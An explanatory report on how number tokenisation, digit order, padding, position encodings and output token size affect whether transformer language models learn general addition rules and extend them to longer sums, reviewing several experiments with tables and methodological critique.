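# How Input Representation Affects Whether AI Models Learn General Rules

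## What it means to learn a rule

Input representation is the form in which a machine-learning model receives its data. For a language model, a program that learns from text and produces text, this includes whether the number 478 arrives as three separate digits or as a single unit, whether the answer to a sum starts with the hundreds or the units, and whether a grid of coloured squares arrives as one long string of characters. A person would hardly notice these choices, and they do not change the facts being represented. Researchers want to know whether they determine if a model learns a rule that works on every case or a set of tricks that works on cases resembling the training data.

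Addition is the usual test case because its rule is undisputed and a computer can generate and check as many sums as a researcher wants.

### How a language model handles text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters. A separate program, the tokeniser, first splits the text into these tokens. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that turns frequent chunks of text into tokens. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Barolo also explains that, until recently, language models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they received the word in chunks rather than as separate letters. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that the tokeniser is a core modelling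 decision, though engineers have tended to treat it as routine infrastructure.

In next-token prediction, the model is given some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the words "So long and thanks for" are followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. To produce text, the model picks a token, adds it to the end of the input and predicts again, so it writes from left to right.

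Training uses the same prediction on existing text. At each position, the training algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) to make that token more probable. The algorithm tries to lower the training loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. It doesn't depend on how the model reached that probability, so if the model gives the correct answer to a sum the same probability, the loss is the same whether the weights add up the columns or reproduce a memorised result.

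Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes all the tokens of its input in parallel. Parallel processing alone loses the order of the tokens, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same three items to the model. Position encoding tells the model where each token is. In the simplest version, the model adds a list of numbers, different for every position, to the list of numbers representing the token. Arithmetic depends heavily on this information because the model has to find out which digits of the two numbers line up. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) points out that position encodings learned on inputs of length 20 may be useless at length 50.

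A transformer makes each prediction in one pass through its layers, so it does the same amount of computation for the first digit of a hard sum as for a comma. To get around this limit, *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the scratchpad, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In the paper's example, 29 + 57, the model copies the problem, writes a line recording 6 with 1 to carry, then a line recording 8 with nothing to carry, and then gives 86. Each line requires only one small step, and the model can still read the earlier lines.

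### One sum in three formats

To add 478 + 356 by columns, we start on the right. The units give 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and pass 1 to the tens. The tens give 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and pass 1 to the hundreds. The hundreds give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 834. The 1 passed to the next column is called the carry, and a run of columns that a carry travels through is called a carry chain.

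This sum can be given to a model in several forms. A digit token holds one digit, while a multi-digit token holds up to three, or more in some systems. Reversed order means writing each number with its units digit first.

| Format | Tokens the model reads | Tokens it writes, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Digit tokens | 4, 7, 8, +, 3, 5, 6, = | 8, 3, 4 |
| Multi-digit tokens | 478, +, 356, = | 834 |
| Digit tokens, reversed order | 8, 7, 4, +, 6, 5, 3, = | 4, 3, 8 |

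Ordinary digit tokens make addition difficult because carries move from right to left while the model writes from left to right. It has to choose the hundreds digit before it has written anything about the columns that affect it. In 478 + 356, this is fairly easy because 7 + 5 is already more than 9, so the tens column produces a carry whatever the ones digits are. In 478 + 326, the tens digits add up to exactly 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the ones column. The sum is 804, but 473 + 326 is 799.

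Reversed order removes the conflict. The model writes the 4 first, and that 4 already shows that a carry has occurred, since 8 + 6 ends in 4 only by passing ten. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues compare the latest output digit to a built-in scratchpad, which is the usual explanation for why models learn reversed addition more easily. With multi-digit tokens, the model writes 834 as one token, so it has to compute both carries in a single pass.

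Tokenisers also differ in how they split long numbers. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that one kind splits 31415926535 into eleven digits and another splits it into 314, 159, 265 and 35. The paper describes the three-digit scheme as roughly equivalent to counting in base 1000, with a thousand "digits" instead of ten. The equivalence is only rough because many tokenisers cut from the left. They split 1337 into 133 and 7, an example from *TokSuite* (2025), so the token 133 stands for 133 tens, but in 133742 it stands for 133 thousands. In true base 1000, the cuts would start from the right and each chunk's position would have a fixed value. Place value, the principle that a digit's value depends on its position, which children also have to learn, is therefore less regular for a model that reads left-cut chunks.

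Both schemes are widely used. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen and early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open GPT models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits.

### Procedures and patchworks

In this report, a procedure is a step-by-step method, such as column addition, that gives the right answer for every valid input. A patchwork is a collection of partial rules and memorised cases that together give right answers on familiar inputs.

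A model can add very accurately without having learned the general rule. Suppose it works out each digit of a sum from that digit's own column and the two columns to its right, and ignores everything further along. It goes wrong only when both of those neighbouring columns add up to exactly 9 and a carry arrives from beyond them. In long numbers with random digits, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten and a carry arrives about half the time, so the model gets roughly one digit in 200 wrong. On an ordinary test, nearly every digit would be correct, and the few errors would look like careless mistakes.

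Three kinds of test help to tell the two apart. The first uses unseen cases, meaning new combinations of the same size as the training examples. These expose pure memorisation, though the shortcut above would pass nearly all of them. The second uses inputs longer than any in training, which are harder for the shortcut. Success on these is called length generalisation, and Ni's (2026) survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* includes it in the definition of carrying out an arithmetic procedure faithfully. The third uses rare cases of familiar size. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues give the example 381 + 619 = 1000, where a carry travels through all three columns. This happens in fewer than one in 200 random pairs of three-digit numbers, and the shortcut would lose the leading 1. A model that handles new combinations and longer cases correctly shows systematic generalisation, the property that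 most of the debate is about.

No finite set of tests can completely settle which rule a model has learned. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) takes this point from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they fit equally well with an operation Kripke named "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Those answers cannot show which of the two operations the person was following. A model's training data and test results are also finite, so even if it scores well on longer sums, some quus-like rule still fits its answers.

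The argument may prove too much, since it applies equally to people, and we still accept that accountants can add. In practice, tests can refute a particular patchwork but can never rule out every one. Barman and colleagues offer a more usable sign. A system that follows the rule should get worse gradually as sums grow, through slips and limits of memory, whereas a sudden collapse just past the training length suggests that it had not learned a general rule. This sign is reasonable but not decisive, since a transformer whose weights do carry out column addition could also collapse at that point because its position signals stop being meaningful there.

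*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) allows that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model, although researchers tend to treat a "bag of heuristics", their phrase for something close to a patchwork, as the opposite of a general algorithm.

### Three meanings of "learnable"

A claim that a format makes a rule learnable, or that a transformer cannot learn addition, can mean at least three things.

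The claim that a model can learn a rule may mean one of three things. It may mean that the rule is expressible, so that some setting of the model's weights computes it. To be useful, this claim must require one setting that works at every input length, because a big enough model can store a table of answers for any fixed length. It may mean that the rule is trainable, so that training reaches such a setting with a realistic amount of data. Or it may mean that the rule extends, so that the learned solution keeps working outside the training range.

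A model can be capable of expressing a rule and still have great trouble learning it. The standard example is parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, list it among such tasks for transformers. One theory they discuss, due to Hahn and Rofin, attributes the difficulty to the function's sensitivity. Changing any single symbol flips the answer, and for functions like that the good settings of the weights are isolated, sharp points that gradual adjustment is unlikely to hit. A model can also learn a rule on its training examples without extending it to longer ones. For example, it might add perfectly up to the length of the longest training example and fail beyond that.

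Studies of input format test different senses of learning a rule, which accounts for some of their apparent disagreement. Zhou, Wang and colleagues mainly compare how much data a model needs to reach a given accuracy in different number bases. A model may still be able to learn the task in a base that requires more data. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues instead consider whether a model can handle longer inputs than it was trained on. They conjecture that a transformer will probably do so if a short program, written in a language designed to match a transformer's operations, solves the task at all lengths, and if the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that is right only on familiar cases. They offer this as a predictive tool and do not claim that the trained weights contain the program.

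Theoretical work divides in a similar way. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) gives guarantees for an idealised learner and deliberately leaves out the step-by-step weight updates by which real models learn. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training with such updates finds a solution that extends to longer inputs, for one specific task with written-out steps. Neither theorem can replace the other. The difference matters when choosing a format. If a rule merely takes many examples to learn from digits in a certain arrangement, more data will eventually be enough, but if no setting of the weights computes the rule from that arrangement in one pass, more data will not help.

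### Rival explanations for a failure

Suppose a model adds eight-digit numbers well and twelve-digit numbers badly. The format may be to blame, perhaps because the tokeniser splits the longer numbers at awkward places or because the model has to write the first digit too early. But the cause may also be something other than format. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) makes a strong case for the importance of tokenisation, yet it also lists architecture, training data, scale and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) among the things that shape what a model learns.

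Training data is often the most plausible alternative to input format as an explanation for a model's failure. If the training sums used random digits, few of them contained long carry chains, so a shortcut that ignores such chains worked on almost all of them. The model would then fail on long chains in any format until it was trained on more of them.

A model's architecture includes its position encoding, which can fail at new lengths regardless of how the digits are represented, and the way its layers let one token use information from others. The effect of size is harder to interpret. A larger model may succeed because a smaller one has too few layers or weights to carry out enough steps in one pass. But a larger model can also memorise more, and Nye and colleagues note that a transformer may be big enough to store correct answers for every input up to a certain size. Success after scaling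 up is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a procedure, unless it also gets longer and rarer cases right.

Finally, the model may lack room to write out intermediate steps. If it fails when it must answer at once but succeeds with a scratchpad, it can evidently carry out each step of the method, and its failure came from having to do them all in a single pass.

These explanations overlap. Reversing the digits changes the format, but it also gives the model a kind of scratchpad, since each digit it writes carries information needed to compute the next one. The cleanest check is to train models that differ in only one respect. Rewriting the prompt for a finished model is easier, but it tests something different, because it changes only the format of the prompt, not the format of the training data.

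## Rewriting the same sums in different formats

To compare number formats, researchers write the same set of sums in each one and train a fresh copy of the same model on each version. They count how often each copy gets new sums exactly right, ideally including sums longer than any in training. Because the task, model and underlying sums stay the same, any difference in accuracy between the copies should come from the format.

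### Seven ways to write 832

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) ran an influential version of this experiment in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*. They took copies of T5, a model already trained on a large body of ordinary text, and fine-tuned them on addition, which means training them further on that one narrow task. Each copy had 220 million weights and went through the same 1,000 sums 100 times. The table gives the results on new sums about as long as the longest in training.

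| Format | How it writes 832 | Accuracy after 1,000 training sums |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary numeral | 832 | Zero from five digits up |
| Separate digits | 8 3 2 | Falls with length, zero at 15 digits |
| Underscores | 8_3_2 | Falls with length, zero at 15 digits |
| Padded digits | 0 8 3 2 | About 20% at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40% to 60% from 5 to 15 digits, fails at 20 |
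| Place markers | 8 100 3 10 2 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |
| Compact place markers | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

T5 probably did so badly with ordinary numerals because of its tokeniser, which might split 132 into 1 and 32 but 232 into 23 and 2. To add these two numbers by columns, the model would have to match the units digit inside the token 32 with one that is a token by itself.

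Spaces between the digits solve that problem, but nothing in 8 3 2 marks the 8 as hundreds. The model has to count the digits that follow it, which gets harder as numbers grow. With place markers, the model can add the tens without counting, by finding the digit next to 10e1 in each number, however long the numbers are. Number words contain similar markers ("hundred", "thousand"), which may be why accuracy with them held steady up to 15 digits.

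With much more training, T5 models with compact markers got at least 99.8% of additions right on numbers of up to 60 digits. When Nogueira and colleagues raised the number of training sums to 10 million, for numbers of up to 30 digits, almost every format rose above 99.9% accuracy. Ordinary numerals were the exception, with an error rate of only 2.1%. Within the lengths that the model trained on, the main effect of the format was on how many examples the model needed.

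Models often failed on sums longer than those they had trained on. After training on numbers of up to 15 digits, models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights all scored zero at 20 digits. When models trained on up to 50 digits and were tested at 60, the largest got 98.8% of additions right, but the 770-million model got only 44%. More training data didn't help. A 770-million model trained on up to 30 digits got between 20% and 50% of 60-digit sums right with either 100,000 or 10 million examples. One such model wrote the place markers of its answer correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, then skipped to 10e27 and continued to the end, so the answer was ten digits short.

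Nogueira and colleagues concluded that transformers did not seem able to learn an addition rule that worked regardless of the lengths of the numbers in training, whatever the model's size or amount of training data. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* uses the point about data to argue that scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and data, cannot predict length generalisation.

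### Reversed answers and written-out carries

These results depended heavily on T5's earlier training. Models that started from random weights scored zero on 15-digit sums after the same 1,000 examples, even with place markers. Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, removed this influence by training a small transformer from scratch, with 10.6 million weights and input read one character at a time. They began with numbers of up to three digits and compared four formats, which differ in what the model writes after the question 128 + 367.

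| Format | What the model writes | Training sums needed | Tokens per sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | Stuck just above 85% at 10,000 | 13 |
| Reversed | 594 | Accuracy jumps at about 2,500; 100% takes over 4,000 | 15 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 5 carry 1, 9 carry 0, 4 carry 0, then 495 | 2,000 for 100% | 64 |
| Detailed scratchpad | The same steps, with the remaining digits and each small sum spelled out, then 495 | 1,000 for 100% | 281 |

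The plain format makes the model write the leading digit before it has worked out any carries. Lee and colleagues prove that any method that does this must have access to every digit of both numbers from the start. In the reversed format, each new digit depends only on the two digits in its column and a carry of 0 or 1. In the scratchpad formats, the model also writes down the carry, so it can copy it instead of working it out from the previous column.

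As the maximum length of the sums rose from 5 to 7 to 10 digits, the plain format needed more and more examples, while the number needed by the other three formats stayed roughly constant. Models could still learn plain addition with enough examples. When Lee and colleagues mixed 40,000 plain sums with text by Shakespeare and put a few solved examples in front of each question, the model added three-digit numbers almost perfectly.

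The reversed model seems to have learned each column separately, with some transfer between columns, rather than one general rule. Lee and colleagues removed 500 numbers, half of all those with three digits, from the training sums. The model still added the missing numbers perfectly, so it clearly hadn't memorised whole sums. They then removed the digit 5 from the units column only. The model had seen plenty of 5s in the tens and hundreds, yet it got only 66% of sums with a 5 in the units right. A pupil who understood columns would not have this problem, since 5 + 3 is 8 in every column.

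The models also failed on numbers of lengths they hadn't seen in training. A model trained on one-digit and three-digit numbers could add neither two-digit nor four-digit ones. The detailed scratchpad, which spells out each intermediate step, didn't help. Given 8465 + 3541 after training on up to three digits, the model copied the first number as 8, 4, 6 and recorded that it had three digits. Even when the researchers supplied every intermediate step correctly, so that the model only had to put the digits together, it wrote 1206 instead of 12006.

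The comparison between plain and reversed answers is flawed because the two formats differ in more than the order of the answer. Lee and colleagues first noticed that zero-padding, which adds zeros at the front until all numbers have the same length, improved both formats. They later found that a dollar sign at each end of the sum worked as well as padding, but they added the dollar signs only to the reversed format.

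Padding matters because it lines up the columns. In 653 + 49, the first digit stands for hundreds in one number and tens in the other. In 653 + 049, both first digits stand for hundreds. Writing both numbers backwards, as 356 + 94, also aligns them, because both then start with the units. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested reversal and padding separately and together on longer sums than those in training. All three versions beat the ordinary format by similar margins, and the researchers concluded that reversal helps mainly by aligning digits and only slightly by making carries easier.

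That conclusion probably doesn't apply to Lee and colleagues' experiment. They reversed only the answer, which leaves the two inputs no better aligned, and they measured how much data the model needed to learn sums of short numbers. Easier carrying is still the more likely explanation for their result.

Reversal doesn't always help. In the T5 experiments, which also reversed only the answer, the 220-million-parameter model trained on numbers of up to 50 digits. It then got 86% of 60-digit additions right in ordinary order and none in reversed order. Reversal also doesn't make a model learn in the order a person would, since the small transformers in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) learned the leading digits of a sum first in both formats. Reversal has still become a common default. For example, *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), a study of whether success on longer inputs transfers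 between related tasks, uses it for addition.

### Marking each digit's column

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) studied why models trained on ten-digit sums failed on eleven-digit ones. The models often added neighboring digits instead of the correct ones. On much longer sums, errors were about as common without a carry as with one. The models had more trouble finding the right digits than adding them.

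Zhou, Alon and colleagues then tested the 2021 conclusion about length with several position encodings. Their best combination used reversed numbers, labels in front of the digits (the "index hints" that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had introduced in 2023) and an encoding called FIRE, which learns how the distance between two tokens should affect the model. The best of ten runs, trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Reversed order worked better than ordinary order with every encoding they tried.

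The other runs did much worse. All ten had the same training data and differed only in their random starting weights. They all reached perfect accuracy on the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums varied widely. How long a sum the models could handle also depended on the training lengths. Models trained on up to 10 digits got no further than 10, while those trained on up to 20 reached 25 and those trained on up to 30 reached 45.

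In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) left the digits unchanged and added a learned signal, called an Abacus Embedding, to each one to mark its place within its number. The numbers are written in reverse, so the units digit comes first and gets signal 1, the tens digit gets signal 2, and so on. Digits in the same column therefore always share a signal, and the numbers need no padding.

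Signals learned only from 20-digit numbers would not work on longer ones, so McLeish and colleagues started the count at a random point between 1 and 100 for each batch of training sums. A 20-digit number might then use signals 57 to 76. At test time the count starts at 1 again, and a 100-digit number uses only signals that appeared in training.

The models trained for one day on a single graphics processor, using 20 million sums with numbers of up to 20 digits. The best models reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums, and the approach worked for numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the training length. These results are averages over three runs, which makes them more convincing than the best result from ten runs. Part of the gain came from the architecture. When the researchers also fed the input into every layer again and reused the same layers several times, accuracy rose from 92.9%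 to 99.1% on sums longer than those in training, with numbers of up to 100 digits.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, reached a similar result by changing the position numbers a transformer normally gives its tokens. They pad 653 + 49 = 702 with zeros and reverse the answer, giving 653 + 049 = 2070. The digits of 653 get positions 6, 7 and 8, as do the digits of 049. The digits of 2070 get positions 8, 7, 6 and 5, so the 2 shares position 8 with the 3 and the 9 that produce it. When models were trained on sums of up to 30 digits, their median accuracy across several runs stayed above 95% for sums of up to 200 digits. Training on only 10 digits was enough for sums of 70 digits.

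These results contradict the broad 2021 conclusion. Nogueira and colleagues had already suspected that the position encodings were at fault, and correcting them helped far more than extra data had. But the researchers built the idea of a column into the position signals, so the models didn't have to learn it from examples. The models also can't handle numbers longer than the position signals cover, although training on a wider range of starting points can extend that limit. McLeish and colleagues didn't test their method on ordinary language, and it helped much less with sorting. After training on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, their models sorted fewer than 5% of the lists correctly when both limits rose to 30.

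*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains models on sums of binary numbers with fewer than 20 digits and tests them on numbers with up to 60. It notes that standard transformers do badly on such sums without index hints. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that generalizing reliably to much longer inputs remains hard, even with carefully tuned position encodings.

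### Base 10 against base 1000

All of this work on columns gives each digit its own token. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested tokens that cover two or three digits. They trained Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights, each on between 8,192 and 524,288 sums of numbers with up to ten digits. They wrote the numbers in base 10, 100 and 1000, grouping the digits from the right so that each token had a fixed place value.

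In base 1000, 478,912 + 356,204 has two columns, compared with six in base 10. The right-hand column gives 912 + 204 = 1,116, so we write 116 and carry 1. The left-hand column gives 478 + 356 + 1 = 835, so the answer is 835,116. Base 1000 has fewer carries, but its addition table has a million pairs of symbols instead of a hundred.

Each symbol also appears less often in larger bases. A nine-digit number is nine tokens from a set of ten in base 10, but three tokens from a set of a thousand in base 1000, so on average the model sees each base-10 token 300 times as often. Zhou, Wang and colleagues think this is why base 10 needed less data than the other two when they trained models from scratch. The gap didn't close in larger models.

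After fine-tuning, models that had already learned from ordinary text performed about equally well on addition in all three bases. Pythia's own tokeniser uses multi-digit tokens, so these models had already been trained on many examples of them, which may have made up for the disadvantage of such tokens.

Other experiments support the result for models trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues compared tokens of one, two and three digits in models of 100 million, 900 million and 3 billion weights. In the 900-million-weight models, single digits did best on both familiar and longer lengths. Results with the wider tokens improved in larger models, but were never clearly better than those with single digits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares three-digit tokens on six-digit addition with a tokeniser that turns most numbers into a single token. The model's internal representations of numbers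 came to encode properties such as whether a number is even when it used three-digit tokens, but encoded none of these properties with the other tokeniser. Baeumel and colleagues found in 2026 that changing only the tokenisation changes how well a small transformer learns three-digit sums, mainly because of the tokens it has to output.

The models failed on longer sums in all three bases. Zhou, Wang and colleagues asked a fine-tuned base-10 model to add 3 to 83,186,863,480, a number one digit longer than any in training. It answered 8,318,686,351, having dropped the last digit and then added 3 correctly to what was left. A fine-tuned base-1000 model got about 90% of sums right when one number had 11 digits and the other had up to eight. An 11-digit number takes four tokens in base 1000, as a ten-digit number does, so these numbers had no more tokens than those in training. The model's accuracy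 quickly fell to zero once a number needed five tokens, so it had not learned a more general rule.

### What else changes with the format

The 11-digit case shows how easily this kind of experiment can mislead, because the same sum tested length generalisation in one format but not in the other. The format also affects how many tokens a model trains on. Lee and colleagues' detailed scratchpad needed the fewest sums, but 1,000 of them come to 281,000 tokens. The simplified scratchpad used 128,000 tokens, and the reversed format used the fewest, about 60,000 for 4,000 sums.

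The format also changes how much computation the model does. A transformer makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes, so it gets three passes to write 834 as digits, one to write it as a single token and more than 250 for a detailed scratchpad. A format may therefore help because it provides more computation, whatever the extra tokens contain. Lee and colleagues replaced the digits and carries in the simplified scratchpad with random ones but kept the final answers correct. The model needed more examples but still learned to add with full accuracy, so a perfect score in a scratchpad format doesn't prove that the model uses the scratchpad.

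A number format that works well in a model trained on it from the start can fail in a model already trained on another. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on 1,000 examples per task. Writing the digits of the answers in reverse order raised its accuracy on addition from 34% to 81% but lowered it on subtraction from 85% to 66%. They suspect that the model had to unlearn the ordinary order first. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning in the usual format improved its arithmetic a good deal, but every change to its tokeniser, position encoding or number format made the result worse.

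The effect of format also depends on the size of the model. With coupled positions, Cho and colleagues' one-layer models did best with padding and reversed answers, and without any reversal they made mistakes even on sums of lengths seen in training. Their six-layer models did better with the ordinary format and got slightly worse with padding and reversal. Cho and colleagues suspect that the larger models had enough spare capacity to learn a shortcut.

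A good format experiment should therefore include these controls:

- Use the same sums in every format, and balance them by length and number of carries. If we pick pairs of numbers below 1,000 at random, only about one pair in 10,000 consists of two single digits.
- Change one thing at a time. The order of the inputs, the order of the answer, the padding and the symbols around the sum are separate choices.
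- Count the training data in tokens as well as in sums.
- Measure length in digits and in tokens, and test beyond the training range in both.
- Add a version with meaningless steps of the same length, to separate the effect of extra passes from the effect of useful content.
- Train models from scratch as well as fine-tuning finished ones, in more than one size.
- Repeat each run with different random starting weights and orders of examples, and report all the runs.

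## Separating what a model reads from what it must write

A tokeniser splits both the question and the answer, so many experiments on number format change both what the model reads and what it writes. When Zhou, Wang and colleagues moved from base 10 to base 1000, their models had to read and write larger tokens. Researchers have mostly attributed the results of such experiments to the input, since a model that receives 478 as one symbol has no direct access to its digits. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the output matters more, because the size of the answer's tokens determines how much the model must work out in one pass through its layers.

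### One choice among 1,000 or three among 10

Their example is 347 + 231 = 578. A model with three-digit tokens writes the answer as one token, and a random guess from 0 to 999 is right one time in 1,000. A model with digit tokens writes three tokens, and a random guess at each is right one time in ten, so the chance of guessing the whole answer is the same (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1000). The total training loss at the start is also the same, since one choice among 1,000 gives a loss of 6.9 and three choices among ten give 2.3 each.

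The two formats differ in how training corrects mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly favours 588. With digit tokens, only the tens digit produces a large error, so training mainly adjusts the computation behind that digit. The model also receives the correct earlier digits during training, so a mistake in one digit does not affect training on the next. With a whole-number token, 588 is one of 999 wrong symbols, and the error does not single out the tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the two models learn different tasks, even though the sums are identical before tokenisation.

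They also write that a whole-number token earns no partial credit for correct digits, which overstates the difference between the two formats. Suppose a whole-number model has worked out only that the answer lies between 500 and 599. If it spreads its probability evenly over those hundred tokens, its loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6. A digit model that knows the same thing has a loss of 0 on the 5 and 2.3 on each of the other two digits, which also adds up to 4.6. Partial knowledge therefore lowers the loss in both formats. However, the whole-number model has to learn that the tokens for 500 to 599 belong together, because they start out as unrelated symbols.

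A single output token can also come with many error signals. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, wrote each number as one token containing the 64 bits a computer would use to store it. An extra output layer predicts every bit, and each bit has its own error. Models with 117 million weights learned comparison, addition, multiplication and division almost perfectly this way. They did worse than models with ordinary number tokens at averaging a list, which Kreitner and colleagues attribute to having only one pass for several steps. Digit tokens therefore have two separate advantages, more passes and more error signals, but this experiment does not isolate the effect of either because it also changed the input.

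### Changing one side at a time

Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers on three-digit addition to find out whether the tokenisation of the question or of the answer matters. The models had four layers, about 3.4 million weights and the same vocabulary of 1,003 tokens: every integer from 0 to 999, a plus sign, an equals sign and a padding token. They differed only in whether a number such as 347 appeared as one token or three, a choice made separately for the question and the answer. A model could read [347, +, 231, =] and write the answer digit by digit, or read digits and write the answer as one token.

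The researchers wrote all numbers in reverse and computed the loss only on the answer. For each of the four combinations, they tried 18 training settings, varying the size of each weight adjustment and the penalty on large weights, and ran each setting from ten random starting points, for a total of 720 models. The table gives the average accuracy of each combination's five best checkpoints (saved copies of a model) on 500 sums held out of training.

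| Model reads | Model writes | Whole answer right | Hundreds right | Tens right | Units right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | 96.4% | 92.2% | 85.7% |

The learning curves support the argument about output. At the training setting that Baeumel and colleagues judged best, models that wrote digit tokens learned quickly and reliably, while models that wrote whole-number tokens learned unreliably and ended lower. The curves looked much the same whichever kind of token the model read.

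The accuracies in the table fit the argument less well. If only the output mattered, the two kinds of model that write whole numbers would score about the same, but the one that reads digits got 98.9% and the other got 85.3%. Letting the weaker model read digits removed about nine-tenths of its errors, and so did letting it write digits instead. These accuracies are therefore not evidence that the output matters more than the input.

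The curves and the table conflict partly because they measure different things. The curves show ten runs at one setting, so they measure how easily a typical run learns. The table shows the best five checkpoints from 180 runs, so it measures how well a model can do after an extensive search. Selecting the best checkpoints favors a format whose runs vary a lot. That probably can't explain the whole gap, though, because the worst of the five selected models that read digits and wrote whole numbers scored 96.8%, while the best of those that used whole numbers for both input and output scored 89.4%. The difference between 98.9% and 98.6% is only one or two sums out of 500, so it isn't meaningful.

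The errors of the weakest models suggest why either change helps. Nearly all of their wrong answers had the wrong units digit, even though the units column is the only one that never receives a carry. About three-quarters of the wrong answers had the right hundreds digit. These models seem to have learned roughly how large the answer should be without learning to add in columns. The token 347 is an arbitrary symbol, and a model can learn that it ends in 7 only from how it behaves in many sums. Digit tokens in the question show the units digit directly, and digit tokens in the answer give the model a separate error signal when it gets the units digit wrong.

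Large output tokens therefore made three-digit addition harder to learn, but not impossible. Outside arithmetic, their effect also depends on the size of the model. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated input from output in models that learned strings of three different characters generated by a formal grammar. Reading three characters at a time helped at every model size, whereas predicting three at a time helped a model with 85 million weights and hurt one with 2.4 million. Huang and colleagues also describe the output vocabulary as setting how fine-grained the prediction task is.

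### What a model works out before it writes

Baeumel and colleagues' minimal computation hypothesis is that a model computes what its next token requires, and that training puts no direct pressure on it to compute more. They therefore predict that a digit model will have computed only the first digit of a reversed answer just before writing it, while a whole-number model will have computed all three digits before writing its answer.

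They tested this with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal activity. In models that wrote digits, probes at the equals sign could read only the units digit. For the other two digits, the probes were right 10% to 18% of the time in the last layer, compared with 10% for guessing. In models that wrote whole numbers, all three digits were readable by the last layer, though the units digit was harder to read when the input was also whole numbers. A failed probe does not prove that the information is missing, but which digits the probes could read followed the output format rather than the input format.

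Reversed addition is the easiest case for the hypothesis because a model gains nothing by looking ahead. Baeumel and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with digits in the usual order, where carries force a model to look ahead. Using probes, they found that the models that wrote digits looked ahead.

| Tokens the model reads (all write digits) | Second digit, reversed order | Second digit, usual order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, usual order |
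|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

Baeumel and colleagues attribute the rise to the carry, because the model cannot get the current digit right without some knowledge of the next one. This is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the difference between the two rows. Both kinds of model wrote the same tokens, and the selected checkpoints of both got every test sum right, yet those that read whole numbers had worked out far more of the answer in advance. The input therefore seems to have changed how the models added.

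The claim about training pressure needs a qualification, because training can also teach a transformer to prepare for later tokens. The computation at later tokens uses information stored at earlier ones, so an error on a later token also adjusts the weights through the earlier computation. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured the effect by training models without that adjustment. On an artificial task that a model could solve only by preparing ahead, models trained normally succeeded almost perfectly, while those trained without the adjustment did little better than always answering zero.

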